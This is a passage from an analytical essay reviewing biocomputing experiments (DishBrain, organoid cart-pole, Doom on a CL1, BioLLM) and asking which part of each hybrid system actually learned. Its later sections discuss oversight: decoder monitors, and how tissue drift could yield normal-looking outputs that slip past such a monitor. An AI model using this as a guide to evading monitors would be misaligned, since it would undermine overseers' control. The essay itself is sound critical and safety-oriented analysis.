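DishBrain replaced this single response with a game. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used the location and rate of pulses from eight electrodes to signal the ball's position in *Pong*. Activity in one part of the array moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. The feedback resembled that of the digit experiment. The neurons received fast, regular pulses for a tenth of a second after a hit, and slow, unpredictable ones for four seconds after a miss. The ball also restarted in a random direction after each miss.

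The main test covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. Mouse neurons played 101 of them and human neurons 138. The controls were chips that held fluid but no cells, a simulated paddle that moved at random, and living cultures that moved the paddle without any information about the ball. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. Only the mouse and human cultures that received the full game improved significantly, and in the later period they had longer rallies than every control group. But the human cultures started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was making up that difference.

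A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals. Others received silence, and then the game restarted. In a third group, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the first group improved over time, so information about the ball was not enough, and the consequences of a hit or miss mattered. But a miss brought four seconds of pulses and a hit only a tenth of a second, so the hit and miss signals differed in length and rate as well as in predictability. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation statistics differed between their control experiments.

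The title's claim that the neurons "exhibit sentience" drew an unusually public objection. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers defended scientists' negative reaction and disputed the claim that one layer of neurons had behaved intelligently and sentiently. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' site, argued that even "playing Pong" was a metaphor, since the same inputs and outputs could stand for hundreds of other things.

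In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), the DishBrain team replied that they had meant the word in a modest technical sense, defined in their original paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They also proposed that papers in the field include glossaries. But most readers take the word to mean a capacity to feel, and *Pong* scores are no evidence of that, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point. The controls give some support to the separate claim that performance improved within sessions.

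### Balancing a pole

In the cart-pole problem, a player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave this task to 16 organoids in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*. The cells came from mice, as ScienceAlert explains, though some news reports described them as human.

The team recorded each organoid on a high-density array, then sent 50 pulses to each promising neuron to see which others responded. An experimenter used this map to choose two neurons to receive the pole's angle, two to control the cart, and five to twelve others for training. An attempt ended when the pole tilted by more than 16 degrees. The organoid received no feedback while it kept the pole up. After a failure, the software sent training pulses only if the average of the last five attempts had dropped below the average of the last twenty.

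In one of three conditions, the organoid received no training pulses. In another, the software stimulated five training neurons at random. In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement-learning algorithm tracked how performance changed after each pair of neurons received pulses, and favoured the pairs that had preceded improvements. Each training cycle lasted about 15 minutes, usually followed by 45 minutes of rest. The researchers called a cycle proficient if the 90th percentile of its attempt durations exceeded 20.5 seconds, a threshold they took from the top 1% of results by a random controller.

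| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced a rise from 4.5% to 46%, which compares random training in the alternating experiments with adaptive training in experiments that used only that method. Within the alternating experiments, the rise was from 4.4% to 22.8%, still fivefold.

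A rising score doesn't prove that neurons have learned. Robbins and colleagues cite a study in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no cells, also improved at *Pong* when researchers connected it to the game. Comparing adaptive with random training gives more convincing evidence, because a passive material would not obviously do better with well-chosen pulses than with random ones. However, the algorithm that selected the pulses was learning too, which complicates the result. The experimenters also picked different input and output neurons if an organoid never reached ten seconds in its first cycle, so the percentages describe organoids with a promising set-up.

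The same training pulses could improve an organoid's performance at one time and worsen it at another. The gains disappeared after about 45 minutes of inactivity, and *Lab-Grown Brain Cells Just Passed a Classic AI Test* (2026) also describes the learning as short-term only. Periods of good and bad performance lasted several hours in the continuous experiments, but they didn't amount to a stable skill.

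### A search through 1,296 settings

Robbins and colleagues searched for good training pulses one organoid at a time, while Zhou and colleagues searched for stimulation settings that would make many cultures learn. In Zhou and colleagues' food-finding task, a sensor detects whether the smell of food is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The encoder turns this into a pulse rate and sends it to all the input electrodes at once. Three other regions of the array stand for turning left, going forward and turning right, and the agent takes the action whose region is most active relative to its usual level. A programmer could solve the task with three rules, but the culture has to develop a link between each pulse rate and the correct region.

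If an action earned a positive reward, the culture received five regular bursts at 100 hertz. Otherwise it received random pulses. The team kept this procedure fixed and varied six properties of the encoding: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the current, the width of each pulse, and two settings for the speed of the game. Each property had three or four possible values, which made 1,296 combinations.

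The first stage used 16 cultures and reduced the list to 64 settings. The second tested these on ten more cultures, half of which played a single game of 150 steps and half five games of 30 steps with two-minute rests between them. Twelve settings, fewer than one in a hundred of the original list, consistently beat the baselines. The whole search took about 4,000 hours of play across 26 cultures. The settings had some success in cultures that hadn't been used to produce the shortlist, so they aren't specific to one culture.

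Zhou and colleagues trained a Deep Q-Network (DQN) for comparison, an artificial network that learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. With the same number of steps, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the single long game and 1.25 times as much over the five short ones. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a baseline made from replayed spontaneous activity.

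The team tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN, and every one needed at least four times as many games to match the cultures. But an artificial agent can easily play those extra games. The team also left out simpler methods, such as a table with one entry for each combination of smell and action, which would probably learn a three-way choice much faster. The cultures learned from few examples by the standards of a DQN, but the result doesn't show that they are better than software at finding food on a grid.

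To test whether the cells were responsible, the team measured agreement, the share of steps on which the action matched the sensor. Guessing would give 33%. These are the results for the five short games:

| Group | First game | Fifth game | Average change per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39.3% | 52.8% | +3.3 points |
| Worst 1% of settings | 21.4% | 15.9% | −1.2 points |
| Best recordings, decoding permuted | 32.1% | 29.4% | −0.7 points |
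| Fluid without cells | 6.6% | 9.3% | +0.5 points |

The improvement was smaller in a broader group. Among the best 10% of settings, agreement rose from 35.5% to 42.0%.

The control without cells makes it unlikely that the electronics solved the task alone. However, it isn't a very fair comparison, because an empty chip gives the decoder almost nothing to count. That may be why the control scored so far below chance.

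For the permuted control, the researchers replayed the best recordings with the three regions reassigned to different actions. The upward trend disappeared, which they take as evidence that performance depended on the correct mapping. The average change across the permuted mappings can't support this conclusion, because it follows arithmetically from the change under the true mapping. Three regions can be assigned to three actions in six ways, and exactly two of the six produce the right action at any given step, so the six agreement rates must average one third. If the true mapping improves by 3.34 points per game, the other five must get worse by an average of 0.67, the figure in the results, whatever caused the improvement.

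In the arrangement that swapped left and right but left forward in place, agreement still rose by 2.2 points per game. The best cultures had mostly learned when to go forward, as Zhou and colleagues note.

### The settings that made things worse

The worst 1% of settings may be the most interesting part of the experiment for oversight. Agreement in this group began below chance and fell further, while the chips without cells stayed flat, a significant difference (p = 0.0055). Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as real biological adaptation that was not aligned with the designers' task.

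The control without cells supports part of that interpretation because it indicates that something in the living tissue changed, but it doesn't show that the feedback caused the change. Le Feber and colleagues note that networks often respond less and less to repeated stimulation, even when it is slow, and a fading response could lower agreement without any learning. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that effects may have carried over from one trial to the next. Separating these explanations would require rerunning the worst settings with the same amount of feedback delivered at random times. If agreement fell just as much, the feedback would not be the cause.

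Either way, the designers had the same goal and used the same feedback procedure in both groups, but behaviour moved in opposite directions. The feedback signals were not identical, because the pulses took their current and width from the encoding settings. In the best cultures the procedure looks like a reward, and someone who tested only those cultures would not have learned that it could also accompany a steady decline.

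### The robot dog

Some impressive demonstrations involve much less learning. In *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators*, researchers connected human brain organoids to a four-legged robot on an obstacle course. They used graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, to make the neurons respond to light.

When the robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, the robot's computer sent an alert that triggered a preset pattern of light. The organoid responded to the light, and software analysed its activity and controlled the robot. The tissue therefore served as a relay between two pieces of software. The experiment was a good test of the light interface, but a simple light-sensitive switch could have replaced the tissue, so the robot's success is weak evidence that people can train tissue.

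### What counts as a reward to a culture

A dog's brain already has circuits that make a biscuit rewarding. A layer of cortical neurons has no hunger and no dopamine system, so it is unclear why any pulse would act as a reward.

Kagan and colleagues based DishBrain on the free energy principle. According to this theory, a system that maintains itself behaves as though it had a model of its surroundings and tries to keep its *free energy* low:

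F = −ln p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability that the model assigns to the sensory input s, so −ln p(s) is large when the input is surprising. D is never negative and measures how far the system's current beliefs are from the best ones it could hold given that input. ("Belief" here means only a probability distribution, not conscious thought.) The system can lower F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that its input becomes more predictable. If the culture receives unpredictable input when it misses the ball and predictable input when it hits it, a culture that follows the principle should learn to hit the ball.

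Some evidence supports this. As the theory predicted, the cultures' activity was less disordered during play than at rest, and became more disordered after the unpredictable pulses. But silence after a miss increased disorder even more than the pulses did, and the cultures that received silence did not improve over time. Kagan and colleagues explain this by distinguishing disorder inside the culture from unpredictability in its input. They may be right, but a theory is harder to refute if either quantity can be used to defend it. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but "not conclusive".

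Critics of the free energy principle have long raised the dark-room problem, which is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise should stay in a dark room. Defenders answer that animals expect to eat and move about, so a dark room would soon surprise them. This reply requires a model of what the creature expects. Nobody has produced one for neurons cultured in a dish, and Kagan and colleagues list it as future work.

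Simpler explanations may be enough. Shahaf and Marom's procedure needs no internal reward, because the stimulus drives change and removing it leaves the latest change in place. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* builds on this idea. In many neurons, a synapse strengthens when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens when the order is reversed. If the stimulus stops as soon as the output neurons fire, the last input comes just before the output, which strengthens the connection. If the stimulus continues, another input soon follows the output and weakens the connection.

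The idea that cultures simply avoid stimulation fits *Pong* quite well, because a miss brought much more stimulation than a hit, but it fits the silent condition badly. Silence after a miss should have taught those cultures to miss, yet they outperformed the ones without feedback. Kagan and colleagues mention another possibility, that fast regular pulses strengthen recently used synapses while irregular pulses disrupt them.

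The cart-pole experiment makes a single explanation less likely still. Robbins and colleagues sent regular, repeated pulses after poor performance, almost the reverse of DishBrain's arrangement, and the organoids improved. The pulses were not a reward in any ordinary sense. The algorithm kept them because better results had followed them before. "Reward" is therefore a label that the designers attach to a signal, and the experiments don't settle how the signal works. (If the free-energy account is correct, the unpredictable signal might even be unpleasant, a risk that Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, take seriously.)

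### Whether human neurons would bring human values

Some of these systems use human neurons, which may reassure people who worry about alien machine minds. They hope that such a computer would start out closer to human values than one made from silicon.

The neurons can't have inherited any values from the cell donors. The human stem-cell lines in DishBrain came from the foreskins of newborn boys, who would have formed few values, if any. An adult donor's values wouldn't carry over either, because skin cells don't store them and the new neurons form their connections from scratch.

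The tissue's human genes are a better argument, because evolution has given people a tendency to care for children and to mind what others think of them, and the genome must contain the instructions. But those tendencies also seem to depend on the organisation of a whole brain, including deep structures that regulate hunger, fear and attachment, and on years in a body among other people. A flat layer of cortical cells has neither that organisation nor that experience. Adding dopamine neurons would supply part of the reward system, but engineers would still have to decide what triggers it.

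The experiments provide no evidence of human values either. Mouse and human neurons both improved at *Pong* under the same feedback. Human cultures ended with slightly longer rallies, a difference in ability that Kagan and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence of greater processing capacity. The goal came from the software, and an experimenter who swapped the signals for hits and misses would be trying to train the same cells to miss. The cultures that drifted away from the food in the worst 1% of settings were also human.

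These experiments can't rule out that a much larger organoid with a humanlike structure would be different. Even then, it could turn out cruel, as some people do. For now, a chatbot trained on human writing contains far more information about what people value than a dish of human neurons does.

### How this compares with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is precise in that it calculates a separate change for every weight, although developers may not know what those changes will do in unusual situations. Electrode pulses are less precise because they reach many cells and their effects spread through the network. Experimenters can partly compensate by searching for good stimuli. Robbins and colleagues did this, but found that how well a stimulus worked changed with the state of the tissue, so the search has to continue during use.

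Both methods have side effects. An artificial network can lose an old skill when developers teach it a new one, and training on a narrow task can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Developers can look for such damage by running the old and new versions on the same tests, but once tissue has been trained, its old version no longer exists. Le Feber and colleagues could tell that most of the visible connections had changed, but not how this would affect responses they hadn't tested. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* reports simulations in which different sets of synaptic strengths produced the same behaviour equally well, so networks that behave the same may still differ internally.

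The most obvious weakness of training tissue is that the effects may not last, whereas fine-tuned weights don't fade. DishBrain cultures seemed to learn *Pong* afresh in each session. Kagan and colleagues think this is to be expected, since cortical cells don't specialise in long-term memory. Hippocampal cells might retain more. Shao and colleagues describe a study in which stimulating hippocampal neurons once a second produced correlations between them that lasted more than five hours, though this is far from showing that the cells could retain a skill.

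The fading of training matters most for behaviour that a system rarely needs. Suppose an operator trained a tissue-based controller to stop a machine whenever a person came too close. If that happened once a month, the training might fade in the weeks between, and the controller might fail to stop the machine when someone's safety depended on it. The operator could rehearse the response every hour, but each rehearsal would be more training, with its own side effects. Putting the rule in ordinary software would be much safer.

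Tissue that forgets bad training may not return to its old state, even if its score returns to its old level. Random stimulation wouldn't restore that state either. In le Feber and colleagues' experiments, it changed the connections it affected about as much as training did. An experimenter who regrets a round of feedback has no saved file to reload, and can only give more feedback or wait.

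## Which part of a hybrid system has learned

In many living neural computers the software also learns, and it may account for most or all of the improvement. An experimenter who wants to undo the effects of a round of feedback needs to change the tissue only if the tissue learned from that feedback.

Existing alignment tools work on the encoder and the decoder but miss any behaviour that arises in the tissue. How much they miss depends on what the tissue contributes, which builders often describe vaguely.

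The tissue might only carry information from the encoder to the decoder, as a cable would. It might also transform the information so that the decoder can use it more easily, without changing over time. Or it might learn, meaning that it changes with experience in a way that improves the system's performance. Tissue that only carries information concerns overseers mainly as a source of faults. Overseers can measure a fixed transformation, but tissue that learns can behave differently after they have measured it.

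### Reservoir computing

In reservoir computing, researchers make no attempt to train the tissue. They proceed as follows.

1. An encoder turns each example into stimulation.
2. The tissue responds, and software counts the spikes at each electrode. The response to example i is a list of numbers, rᵢ.
3. After collecting responses to many examples with known answers yᵢ, the researchers fit a readout, often just a weighted sum Wr. They choose the weights W that minimise Σ‖yᵢ − Wrᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖², where λ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small.
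4. They freeze W and test the system on new examples.

The fitting step needs only the recorded responses, so it avoids the problem of gradients that stop at the electrodes.

The tissue can still contribute to the computation. Suppose the answer should be yes when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. No weighted sum of a and b can separate the yes cases from the no cases. But if some neuron c fires only when both inputs are on, then a + b − 2c equals 1 in the yes cases and 0 in the others. A large network contains many such accidental combinations, and the readout gives weight to the useful ones. Activity left over from an earlier input can also let the readout respond to a sequence.

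Everything the system has learned is then in W. Overseers can read and edit W like any other file, but it fits only the tissue that produced the responses, and only while that tissue is in roughly the same state as when it produced them.

Feng Guo, a biomedical engineer at Indiana University, built a well-known example called Brainoware (Zimmer, New York Times, 2025). In a 2023 experiment, his team converted recordings of eight people saying vowels into electrical signals and sent them to an organoid. They then trained a computer to guess the vowel from the organoid's response, and after two days it did fairly well. The computer certainly learned, but the organoid may also have changed during the two days of stimulation, and the improved score can't show whether it did. Researchers could separate the two effects by blocking the organoid's plasticity with a drug and training the computer again.

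### Reading Braille through organoids

A more recent experiment includes a helpful comparison. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) slid a touch sensor on a robot arm across the 26 Braille letters, ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and matched each region to one of the eight electrodes under an organoid on FinalSpark's platform. Four features of the touch, such as its strength and duration, set the number, length, delay and current of the electrical pulses.

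For half a second after each stimulus, software counted the spikes at every electrode. A *support vector machine*, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, then guessed the letter from the eight counts. Random guessing would be correct 3.85% of the time. The classifier was correct 57% to 67% of the time with single organoids and 83% of the time with three organoids together.

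Only the classifier was trained. The organoids received no feedback, so the experiment gives no evidence that they learned. They did transform the signal, since pressing harder on one region of the sensor didn't always produce more spikes at the matching electrode.

Liu and colleagues also gave the same kind of classifier the stimulation pattern itself, leaving out the organoids. It scored 82%. In information theory this is no surprise. If I(L; s) is the information that a signal s contains about the letter L, then

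I(L; response) ≤ I(L; stimulation)

as long as the order of the trials gives nothing away. The tissue can rearrange what the encoder sends, but it can't add anything about the letter. Here the rearrangement was worth about one percentage point.

The organoids did better when the researchers corrupted half the channels:

| Corruption | Stimulation pattern alone | Three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
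| Gaussian noise | 55% | 83% |
| Uniform noise | 67% | 82% |
| Missing values | 59% | 72% |
| Outliers | 65% | 68% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the organoids are not a redundant step. But they added the noise to the numbers just before classification, and the three organoids each respond separately to every letter. Some of the advantage may come from having three responses instead of one. A fairer comparison would use three copies of the stimulation pattern with separate noise added to each.

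### Who played Doom

Sean Cole built the Doom demonstration for a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University. In the video, about 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 appear to steer a character through corridors and fire at enemies. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character moved clumsily and died often. Cole published the code, so anyone can check which parts of the system could have learned.

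The encoder is an artificial network. According to DOOM Neuron, the project's documentation, the encoder receives the character's health, ammunition and position, the positions of up to five enemies and, optionally, the screen image. Ten times a second, it sets a pulse rate and a current for each of eight electrodes.

The decoder is much smaller. It receives eight spike counts, one for each group of electrodes, and scores 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting. A linear decoder of that size has 8 × 54 = 432 weights. One of the eight groups consists of the electrodes that deliver the stimulation, so part of the decoder's input is the immediate response of the cells beside those electrodes.

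Cole, in *doom-neuron*, explains how the encoder learns even though no gradient passes through the cells. It tries a stimulation u in situation x, and the software compares the reward that follows with the reward it expected. In simplified form, each weight w in the encoder then changes by

w ← w + η · A · ∂log p(u|x)/∂w

where η is the step size, A is the amount by which the reward beat expectations, and p(u|x) is the probability the encoder had given to that stimulation. Stimulation that precedes good results becomes more likely. This rule works whether or not the tissue learns. An encoder could find that one stimulation usually makes the character turn left and another usually makes it shoot, then work out when to send each. All the skill would be in the encoder, and the tissue would be an elaborate cable.

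Cole argues that the neurons do the learning, and points to ablations in which zeros or random numbers replaced the spikes. In both cases there was "zero learning". But the linear decoder has no constant term, so its score for action k is just

scoreₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼrⱼ

When every spike count rⱼ is zero, all 54 scores are zero and the program chooses at random. Training cannot improve on that, whichever part of the system had been learning. Random spikes are nearly as bad because they carry no information about the game. Cutting an ordinary cable would cause the same collapse, so the ablations show only that information passes through the spikes.

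Cole has a better argument against the idea that the encoder does all the learning. Rewards still improved in tests with the encoder's weights frozen. However, Cole gives no figures and mentions freezing only the encoder. The decoder's weights can change by default, so the improvement could have come from the decoder.

The public argument has mostly been about the decoder. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to choose the actions itself. In Cole's notes, however, the remark applies to an optional, more complex decoder, and Cole adds that random spikes from the simulator may have been the cause. Buntz also quotes a comment in the code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". The context suggests that this comment describes how Cole divided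 the programs between two machines, not a finding about the neurons. The decoder receives only spike counts, so without informative spikes it could learn only a fixed pattern of actions, such as always turning and shooting. The encoder is the more plausible place for the skill because it has access to the whole game.

Buntz later ran the software without living cells, in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026). The main set of 451 episodes covered 15 random starting points. The agent passed a threshold score in 27% of episodes with the signal intact, 7% with noise and 8% with silence. It never killed an enemy. Results varied widely between starting points, and from some the agent never improved under any condition.

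Buntz takes this as evidence that the decoder doesn't ignore its input, and accepts that a software-only test can't show that neurons learn. But the result is a bigger problem for Cole's argument than Buntz suggests, because Cole inferred that the neurons had learned from the fact that performance depended on an intact signal, and here the same dependence appeared in a system with no neurons.

It's also unclear what the intact signal was. If Buntz used Cortical Labs' simulator, whose spikes don't respond to stimulation, the signal contained no information about the game either. The gap between 27% and 7% would then have come from something else, such as the size or variability of the numbers reaching the decoder.

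Cortical Labs has other evidence. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the learning algorithm on its own, but gives no scores. In a New Scientist article that wjfox reposted in *Brain-on-chip systems and hybrid AI*, Kagan says the chip learned much faster than conventional machine learning. Neither result would show which part of the system learned, because the tissue might help without learning. Its irregular responses might make the software try more varied actions, and it might transform signals in a fixed way that helps the software, as in reservoir computing.

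So the neurons were probably part of the path from game to action, and they may have learned something, but the published evidence doesn't show that they did.

### A language model with neurons attached

Cortical Labs has also shown a CL1 connected to a chatbot. The Blaze's *Living human brain cells are training a chatbot to be 'more like us'* (2026) reports that a narrator in the company's video suggests the system could use "biological intelligence in a meaningful way to select the next token". (A *token* is a word or part of a word.) When a user asked where it would like to go on holiday, the chatbot named a cove that doesn't exist. Language models make such mistakes without any neurons, so we can't learn anything about the tissue from this answer.

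BioLLM, a project by a solo developer who rented a CL1, comes with more detail. According to 4r7i5t, in *BioLLM SmolLM2-360M Distill*, an ordinary language model first proposes several tokens. An encoder turns the proposals into stimulation, the culture responds, and a decoder converts the spikes into a second set of probabilities. The software then blends the two sets. A simple way to do this would be

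p(token) = (1 − α) · p_model(token) + α · p_spikes(token)

The weight α largely determines how much the neurons can affect the output, and the developer doesn't state its value. Suppose α is 0.05, and the language model gives its top token a probability of 60% and the runner-up 20%. Even if the spikes give the runner-up 100%, its combined probability rises only to 24%, while the top token's is still 57%.

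The session with live neurons lasted about ten minutes and covered 200 tokens. The developer reports an "accuracy" of 99% but doesn't define the term. If it means how often the output matched what the language model would have produced alone, the spikes changed two tokens.

The developer then used 60 examples from the session to fine-tune a second language model, adjusting 0.23% of its parameters. The loss was 16.50 in the first pass through the examples, 16.33 in the second and 16.65 in the third. The developer attributes the high values to the two models' different vocabularies, which might explain why the loss was high but not why it did not fall overall. The finished model runs without neurons, and overseers can study it like any other small language model. A listing on Intel's website nevertheless advertises BioLLM as "AI trained on human neurons".

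During testing, the system produced text about feeling alone, which spread widely online. In HackerNoon's *I wired 800000 living neurons into an LLM*, the developer denies that the neurons are suffering and points out that language models routinely produce such text. That seems right and is easy to test. The developer could run the same prompts with the same random seed, using live spikes, recorded spikes and no spikes, and count how often sentences about feeling alone appear. The developer reports controls for experiments on how coherently the culture responds, but none for the choice of words.

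### A plan for finding out

Suppose a hybrid system plays a game in which random play scores 20. The system scores 20 before training and 60 after. The scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Test | Score | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the spikes with noise | 20 | The actions depend on the spikes |
| Replay spikes from an earlier session | 21 | They depend on the response to the current input, not just on typical activity |
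| Use a dish of fluid without cells, and retrain the software | 23 | Electrical leakage between electrodes explains little |
| Use a simulated network that responds but can't learn, and retrain the software | 50 | The software can learn most of the task without learning in the tissue |
| Keep the tissue, freeze all the software when the score reaches 40, and continue the feedback | 46 | Something in the tissue probably improved |
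| Do the same, with feedback at random times | 41 | Most of that improvement depended on when the feedback came |

The scores for noise, the recording and the empty dish fit tissue that only passes signals along, like a cable, just as well as they fit tissue that learns. The simulated network, however, reaches 30 of the 40 points gained, which leaves at most a modest role for learning in the tissue. The last two rows give direct evidence of such learning, worth about five points. These contributions don't have to add up to 40, because software and tissue may adapt to each other.

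If the score instead stayed at 60 with noise, the software would be playing alone and the remaining tests would be unnecessary. If the simulated network also reached 60, there would be no reason to credit the tissue with learning. If the score fell with the software frozen, drift could be hiding real learning, so the experimenter would need to compare the tissue with similar tissue that received no feedback.

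The simulated network is the hardest part to build, because Cortical Labs' simulator does not respond to stimulation. Real tissue with its plasticity blocked by a drug might be a better substitute, if the drug did not change the tissue's ordinary responses. Experimenters should also train a readout directly on the stimulation, as Liu and colleagues did, and repeat every test with several cultures and random seeds.

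Some of this is already normal practice. Zhou and colleagues used fixed software and cell-free chips, so they have better evidence of learning in tissue than the Doom video provides.

### The argument over inflated claims

Many scientists who developed brain organoids wanted to study conditions such as autism, and they worry that biocomputing companies will discredit their research. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist, told Zimmer that "the P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done" and called it "ludicrous" to attribute intelligence to cells in a dish. Biological Black Box, a biocomputing company in Baltimore, says it is building "a new computing life form".

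In November 2025 Pașca hosted a meeting on organoid research at Asilomar in California. STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025) reported fears at the meeting that the term "organoid intelligence", and other claims by biocomputing firms, could cause a backlash. According to Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026), researchers who claim to have created sentience in organoids damage the field's credibility, frighten some people and give false hope to patients' families. Participants blamed companies and journalists, but also university press offices and scientists who oversell results to win funding.

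Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, has a more basic objection. He thinks neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and won't make good general-purpose computers. His prediction could be wrong even if the technology's current advertising is exaggerated.

Company scientists often make more cautious claims than the headlines do. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs says in the Doom video that the neurons play "a lot like a beginner". Kagan told Scientific American that a pocket calculator would beat him at long division, and that people shouldn't imagine the cells enjoy the game. He told Spichak that Doom was a "nice demonstration" of what people with little experience can build in seven to ten days. FinalSpark's Jordan said in the same article that training is the field's biggest challenge.

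The Doom project is good evidence that the CL1 has become easier to program. But Kagan also described the neurons' behaviour as "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning", and to support that claim, the company needs the tests with frozen software. The critics are right about this second claim, although it would go too far to call all talk of learning in a dish absurd.

If overseers believe that the neurons are making the decisions when an artificial encoder is actually making them, they may neglect the encoder, which is the part they could inspect. A company that credits its neurons with every success could also blame them for a failure in its software.

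### Watching the decoder

Every action passes through the decoder, so overseers can control much of the system's behavior there, whichever part has learned. They can log each output and limit how fast the system acts. In the Doom project, they could delete every action that includes shooting, and no pattern of spikes could then make the system shoot. Because the decoder has only eight inputs and a linear rule, they could also calculate the exact probability of each action for any set of spike counts. An alarm could stop the game when the counts look unlike anything in training, and cutting the decoder's output would stop all actions.

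A monitor at the decoder is much less useful when the tissue starts producing normal-looking spikes in the wrong situations. Suppose a robot's decoder moves the arm forward when neuron group A fires more than group B. During training, group A fired when the path was clear. If the tissue changes so that group A also fires when a person is in the way, the decoder receives a familiar pattern and produces a permitted action. Inspecting the decoder's weights would reveal nothing wrong, because they haven't changed.

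A monitor that also receives the camera image could catch this mistake by enforcing a rule, such as never moving forward when a person is within a metre, even if nobody understands the tissue. Such rules work for dangers that somebody has thought of and can describe. For other dangers, overseers would have to predict how the tissue will respond to situations they haven't tried.

The decoder also discards most of what the electrodes record. Activity outside its eight counts can't affect the current action, but it can alter connections in the tissue and so affect later actions. In BioLLM, the developer also used the neurons' responses to train a second model. A monitor on the first system's outputs would have no control over the second model's behavior.

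## Behaviour that changes with time and with every input

Tissue changes even when nobody is trying to train it. A robot controller built on a culture could pass a safety test on Monday and fail the same test on Friday with no change to the encoder or decoder. Zhou and colleagues' update rule g allows for this because its input can be empty. To judge how long a test result stays valid, an overseer has to know how much the tissue changes on its own and how much each input changes it.

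### Changes over seconds, days and months

Some changes last only seconds. A neuron that fires several times in quick succession can run short of the chemicals it releases at its synapses, so its last spikes have less effect than its first. Repetition can also weaken a response more slowly. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, pulsed one electrode under a culture of rat neurons once a second for an hour, and another once a minute. The response to the electrode pulsed every second fell. When they swapped the two rates, that response recovered and the response to the other electrode fell.

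Other changes last for hours or longer. For example, synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the order in which two neurons fire. Synapses also change without any firing. Minerbi, Kahana and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity*, attached a fluorescent tag to a protein in the synapses of rat neurons and photographed the synapses every half hour for days. A brighter spot meant a larger synapse, and probably a stronger one. When the team added a poison that stops neurons from firing, the synapses kept changing size relative to one another, at about half the previous rate. Chemically preserved neurons showed almost no change, so the changes were not an artifact of the imaging. *Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses* cites a series of studies with similar results. These results are good physical evidence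 for the empty input in Zhou and colleagues' rule.

Neurons also show *homeostasis*, a tendency to return to their usual level of activity after a disturbance. In *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks*, the drug baclofen made cultured neurons fire more in unison, but their synchrony was back to normal after 14 hours. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* identifies one mechanism, in which cultures adjust their inhibitory synapses when spiking rises or falls.

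Homeostasis may restore only the activity that people measure. *Long-term Relationships between Cholinergic Tone, Synchronous Bursting and Synaptic Remodeling* describes another experiment, in which a different drug, carbachol, stayed in the fluid for more than 60 hours. The cultures' synchronised bursts recovered after about 40 hours, but their synapses stayed larger than before the drug was added. An operator watching only the bursts would have concluded that the cultures were back to normal.

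Growth and ageing take weeks or months. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, followed 58 cultures through their first five weeks and found that burst patterns changed as the cultures developed. Zhou and colleagues waited 60 days before the first task, which avoided the period of fastest growth. *Incubator-independent cell-culture perfusion platform for continuous long-term microelectrode array electrophysiology* describes a culture whose activity fell steeply later, at about 70 days, a week before the experiment ended. This was a single culture, and others live much longer, but an approval that did not depend on age would still have applied to it after its activity fell.

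Life support can also disturb the tissue. In *A Water Compartment Cell Culture Lid Enables Stable Longitudinal Recording*, researchers changed the culture fluid every three or four days, and the neurons' firing rate shifted temporarily after each change. Evaporation makes the fluid saltier, and the shifts were larger under a conventional lid than under one that limits evaporation.

Pumping the fluid slowly and continuously doesn't remove the problem. Minerbi and colleagues pumped in two dishfuls a day of the same fluid the cells had grown in. Activity rose over the first day or two. The synapses also became more varied in size, even in cultures that the team had prevented from firing. Without the pump, the synapses didn't change this way, but the cultures survived much less well, so an operator can't simply leave the tissue alone between tests.

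### A search for learning that mostly found drift

In *Searching for plasticity*, Wagenaar and colleagues mainly wanted to change neuron cultures on purpose. Several laboratories had reported lasting changes after electrical stimulation, and the team tried about a dozen procedures, many of them close to the published ones. They ran 112 experiments on 18 cultures, after checking that the cells were healthy and reacted normally to drugs.

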